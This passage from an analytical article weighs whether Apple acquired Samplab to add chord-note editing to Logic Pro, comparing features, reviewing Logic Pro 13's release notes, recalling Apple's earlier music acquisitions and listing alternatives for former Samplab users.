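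Logic Pro's tool for correcting single notes is Flex Pitch, which arrived with Logic Pro X in 2013. It shows the notes of a recorded melody as bars that the user can drag up or down. Sound On Sound described it as a tool for monophonic audio, which has only one note at a time. An older Apple manual warns that automatic pitch correction is accurate only on such recordings and tells users to keep chords off the track. Nothing suggests that Apple had removed this limit before the deal. Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac release notes* for versions 12.0 to 12.2 list only minor fixes to Flex Pitch, such as one for a crash when opening certain takes.

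Logic Pro 12.0, from early 2026, also introduced Chord ID, which recognises the chords in a recording. The program's Session Players, which generate accompaniments, can then follow those chords. On 30 June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that it had rebuilt Chord ID to recognise extended chords and inversions, even on a distorted guitar or a slightly out-of-tune piano.

That update came 13 days after the reported date of the Samplab deal, too soon for Samplab's code to have contributed. Apple therefore already had people working on a closely related problem. Naming a chord is easier than editing it, however, because to name one the software only has to work out which notes are present, not how much of the sound belongs to each.

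| Function | Samplab | Logic Pro before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a mix into stems | Vocals, drums, bass, other | The same four, plus guitar and piano |
| Correcting a note in a melody | Yes | Yes, with Flex Pitch |
| Changing one note in a chord | Yes | No |
| Recognising chords | Yes | Yes, with Chord ID |
| Turning audio into MIDI | Yes, including chords | Single melodies only, with Flex Pitch |
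| Making an instrument from one sample | Yes, with Resynthesizer | Yes, with Alchemy and the built-in samplers |

Premise 2 therefore holds mainly because of the third row, and the MIDI conversion of chords is a smaller advantage. AppleInsider also expected the deal to improve stem separation, but Logic Pro offered more stems than Samplab. Samplab's stems may still have been cleaner, though nobody has published a comparison.

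Logic Pro users who wanted to edit the notes in chords could already buy Melodyne and run it inside the program, which gives Apple a commercial reason to add the function itself. Flex Pitch is a precedent. When it appeared, Sound On Sound wrote that Logic users no longer needed separate software to correct the pitch of monophonic recordings. Editing notes in chords would be the obvious next step.

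### Whether Apple bought the note editor

The notice does not identify the assets, but the closure of the note editor suggests that it was among them. If the founders had kept the code, they could have gone on selling subscriptions or sold the editor to someone else.

But if the founders were leaving for Apple, that alone could explain the closure. Apple could also have wanted a different part of the company, such as Resynthesizer, the training data or unreleased research. Resynthesizer seems the least likely of these, because Logic Pro already had several tools for turning samples into instruments. Premise 3 is probably true, but only a list of the assets could confirm it.

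### What Logic Pro 13 contains

Apple released Logic Pro 13 for Mac on 5 November 2026, less than five months after the reported date of the deal. Kirn (2026), in *Logic Pro 13 gets touch right, but stumbles on "intelligent assistant"*, found that it was not a major departure from earlier releases, despite the new version number. Its main additions are touch control, a new browser for sounds, finer drum separation and an AI assistant.

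Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac release notes* do not list editing single notes within chords among the changes in version 13.0. They list two small changes to Flex Time and Flex Pitch. One concerns typed values, and the other keeps edited audio in position when the user changes a project's sample rate. The document is detailed enough to record a corrected spelling in one plug-in, so Apple is unlikely to have left out a major new editing function.

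Poly Pitch, a new feature in the on-screen keyboard, has a misleading name. It lets a musician bend several notes independently while playing a software instrument, but it doesn't change notes in a recording.

Stem Splitter can now divide a drum part into kick, snare, hi-hat, toms, cymbals and other percussion. This is the only new feature that looks much like Samplab's work, since Samplab 2 let users edit individual drum hits. It also fits AppleInsider's prediction of better stem separation. But Apple had already gone from four stems to six in 2025, and splitting the drums was a natural continuation. Apple announced the feature on 27 October, only about four months after the reported deal. It had to be nearly finished by then, so Apple probably started the work before June.

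The assistant accepts typed or spoken requests. Apple's example prompts include isolating the drums in a selected passage and moving a passage to another bar, but not changing a note inside a recording. Reports disagree about whose AI models it uses:

- Kirn says that it runs on Google's Gemini.
- Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple Creator Studio erhält AI-Assistenten und MotionVFX-Inhalte*, says that the new assistants use models from Apple and OpenAI.
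- Voorhees (2026), in *A Closer Look at Apple’s Upcoming Creator Studio Update*, says the same after a week of testing.
- Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple Creator Studio gets powerful new AI features using OpenAI models*, also names OpenAI.

The Apple and OpenAI account is better supported, though Kirn could still be partly right if the Apple models are based on Gemini. Either way, the assistant depends on general language models, so it isn't evidence of Samplab's technology.

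### Why the release settles little

Apple would have needed time to make Samplab's editor part of Logic Pro. It would have to make Samplab's server-based model efficient enough to run on users' own computers, or pay to run it online for far more people. Apple would probably also want to check the rights to the training recordings, and might retrain the model. The new employees would then have to connect it to Logic Pro's existing editors, and testers would need time to find faults.

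Suppose that, if Apple did want Samplab for Logic Pro, there was still only a 10% chance of a finished feature by November. Its absence then had a probability of 90% if the theory is true and 100% if it is false. Starting from the illustrative 56% above, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.56 × 0.9) / (0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 1) ≈ 0.53

The probability falls by only about three percentage points. The new drum separation doesn't raise it much, because Apple might well have added that without Samplab. A release in late 2027 still without chord editing would lower it considerably more, since Apple would have had about a year and a half to finish the work by then.

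Apple's announcement of the November updates, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple Creator Studio adds powerful new AI features* (2026), also doesn't mention Samplab. It names MotionVFX, an earlier Apple purchase whose content is now part of Final Cut Pro, Apple's video editing software. Apple had a marketing reason to mention MotionVFX because video editors already knew the brand. It would have less reason to name Samplab, even if it used Samplab's code.

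### Other possible purposes

GarageBand is the most common alternative in the press. Belfiore mentioned both it and Logic Pro, as did Kolacz (2026) in *Apple przejęło Samplab, aplikację do edycji dźwięku z AI*. GarageBand is free and aimed at beginners, who might like to fix a wrong note without recording the part again. But Apple earns money from Logic Pro, which costs $199.99 once or comes with a Creator Studio subscription, so an expensive new function would make more commercial sense there first. The two programs share much of their technology, so Apple could bring a simpler version to GarageBand later.

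Apple might also limit note editing to subscribers, as it did with the assistant. The assistant requires Creator Studio, which costs $12.99 a month or $129 a year, according to MacRumors' *Paid $200 for Logic Pro?* (2026). However, *«Creator Studio»-Updates* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the improved Stem Splitter is in both versions. Apple would be more likely to limit a feature to subscribers if it needed Apple's servers than if it ran on the user's Mac.

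Samplab's technology could also improve Logic Pro without giving users a note editor. Software that finds every note in a recording could make Chord ID more accurate or help the Session Players follow a performance more closely. Better information about the notes could also improve the search for similar sounds in Logic Pro 13's browser, which already analyses users' samples. If Apple used the technology in these ways, the journalists would be right that it was meant for Logic Pro but wrong about the feature, and outsiders might never notice the connection to Samplab.

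Apple also has uses outside its music-making programs for software that takes recordings apart. Apple Music can lower a song's vocals for karaoke and blend one song into the next as a DJ would. Final Cut Pro users often need to clean up or rearrange a soundtrack. None of these uses obviously requires changing one note in a chord, so they are less likely reasons for buying Samplab in particular.

Apple may have wanted only the engineers. Few people have built a commercial note editor that uses machine learning, and their experience would be useful in many audio projects. The job offers support this explanation, but Apple could have made those without buying any assets. The purchase suggests that Apple at least wanted the freedom to use the founders' earlier work. It may also have been a convenient way to pay the founders and avoid a later dispute over who owned their ideas.

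Logic Pro remains the best guess, because it is the Apple product with the clearest gap that Samplab could fill. Apple is more likely to use Samplab's technology or team in Logic Pro in some way than to add a feature that lets users edit the notes in chords.

### What became of Apple's earlier music purchases

Apple acquired Logic itself in July 2002, when it bought Emagic, the German company that developed it. Apple soon ended the Windows version, although about a third of Emagic's revenue came from Windows products. It kept developing Logic for the Mac and used Emagic's technology in GarageBand, which it released in 2004.

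In 2012 Apple bought Redmatica, a small Italian company whose programs helped musicians build sampled instruments. Redmatica's products disappeared from sale. Apple later added a tool called Auto Sampler, with almost the same name as a Redmatica product, to its live-performance program MainStage and eventually to Logic Pro. Auto Sampler records an instrument note by note and turns the recordings into a playable software instrument.

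The purchase of Camel Audio, a British developer, gives a better idea of timing. Camel Audio closed in January 2015, and its synthesizer Alchemy returned about eight months later, in September, as part of Logic Pro X. Samplab's editor would probably take longer, because Alchemy was a finished product that already ran on users' own computers.

AI Music, a London start-up that Apple reportedly bought in early 2022, is a less encouraging example. Its software generated and adapted music automatically, for instance to match a listener's activity. Apple has never publicly linked a product to the purchase. It may be using the technology without saying so, or it may have dropped the technology and kept the staff.

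Emagic, Redmatica and Camel Audio made tools for musicians, and something recognisable from each reached Logic Pro. AI Music's technology was better suited to listeners, and nothing recognisable from it has appeared. Samplab also made tools for musicians, so these cases give some support to the theory that Apple wanted its assets for Logic Pro. But four deals are a small sample, and people are more likely to remember the purchases that led to a product. Apple may have bought other music companies whose work never reached one.

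### What Samplab's former users can do

Logic Pro would be a poor replacement for many of Samplab's customers, even if Apple added the same editor to it. Logic Pro has no Windows version, and according to Apple's June announcement, the Mac version needs a computer with an Apple chip. A producer who uses FL Studio on Windows would have to buy a Mac and learn a new program. Someone who uses Ableton Live on a Mac could edit a chord in Logic Pro and export the result, but this is much slower than opening a plugin.

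These users have to look at other companies' products:

- Melodyne is the most established choice. It works on Mac and Windows and inside most DAWs, though only the more expensive editions can edit notes within chords.
- RipX, from the British company Hit'n'Mix, separates a finished song into stems and displays the notes in them for editing. It also runs on both systems.
- Ableton Live can convert recorded chords to MIDI, though this loses the sound of the recording.

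Stem separation is much easier to replace. Kirn says every developer now seems obsessed with it, and both Ableton Live and FL Studio have added it. Producers who used Samplab mainly to extract vocals or drums have therefore lost little, but those who used it to change chords in samples have fewer options and may have to pay more than Samplab charged.

Any audio or MIDI that a producer exported from Samplab will keep working because it is an ordinary file. In an old project that still contains the plugin, existing edits may still play offline, but the plugin can't process new recordings. Producers who can still open such projects would be wise to export the edited parts as audio.

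Resynthesizer ran on the customer's device, so it may have kept working after the closure unless it needed Samplab's servers to check the licence. Samplab also sold it outright, but the reported refunds covered only annual subscriptions. It is not known whether people who bought it outright got any money back.
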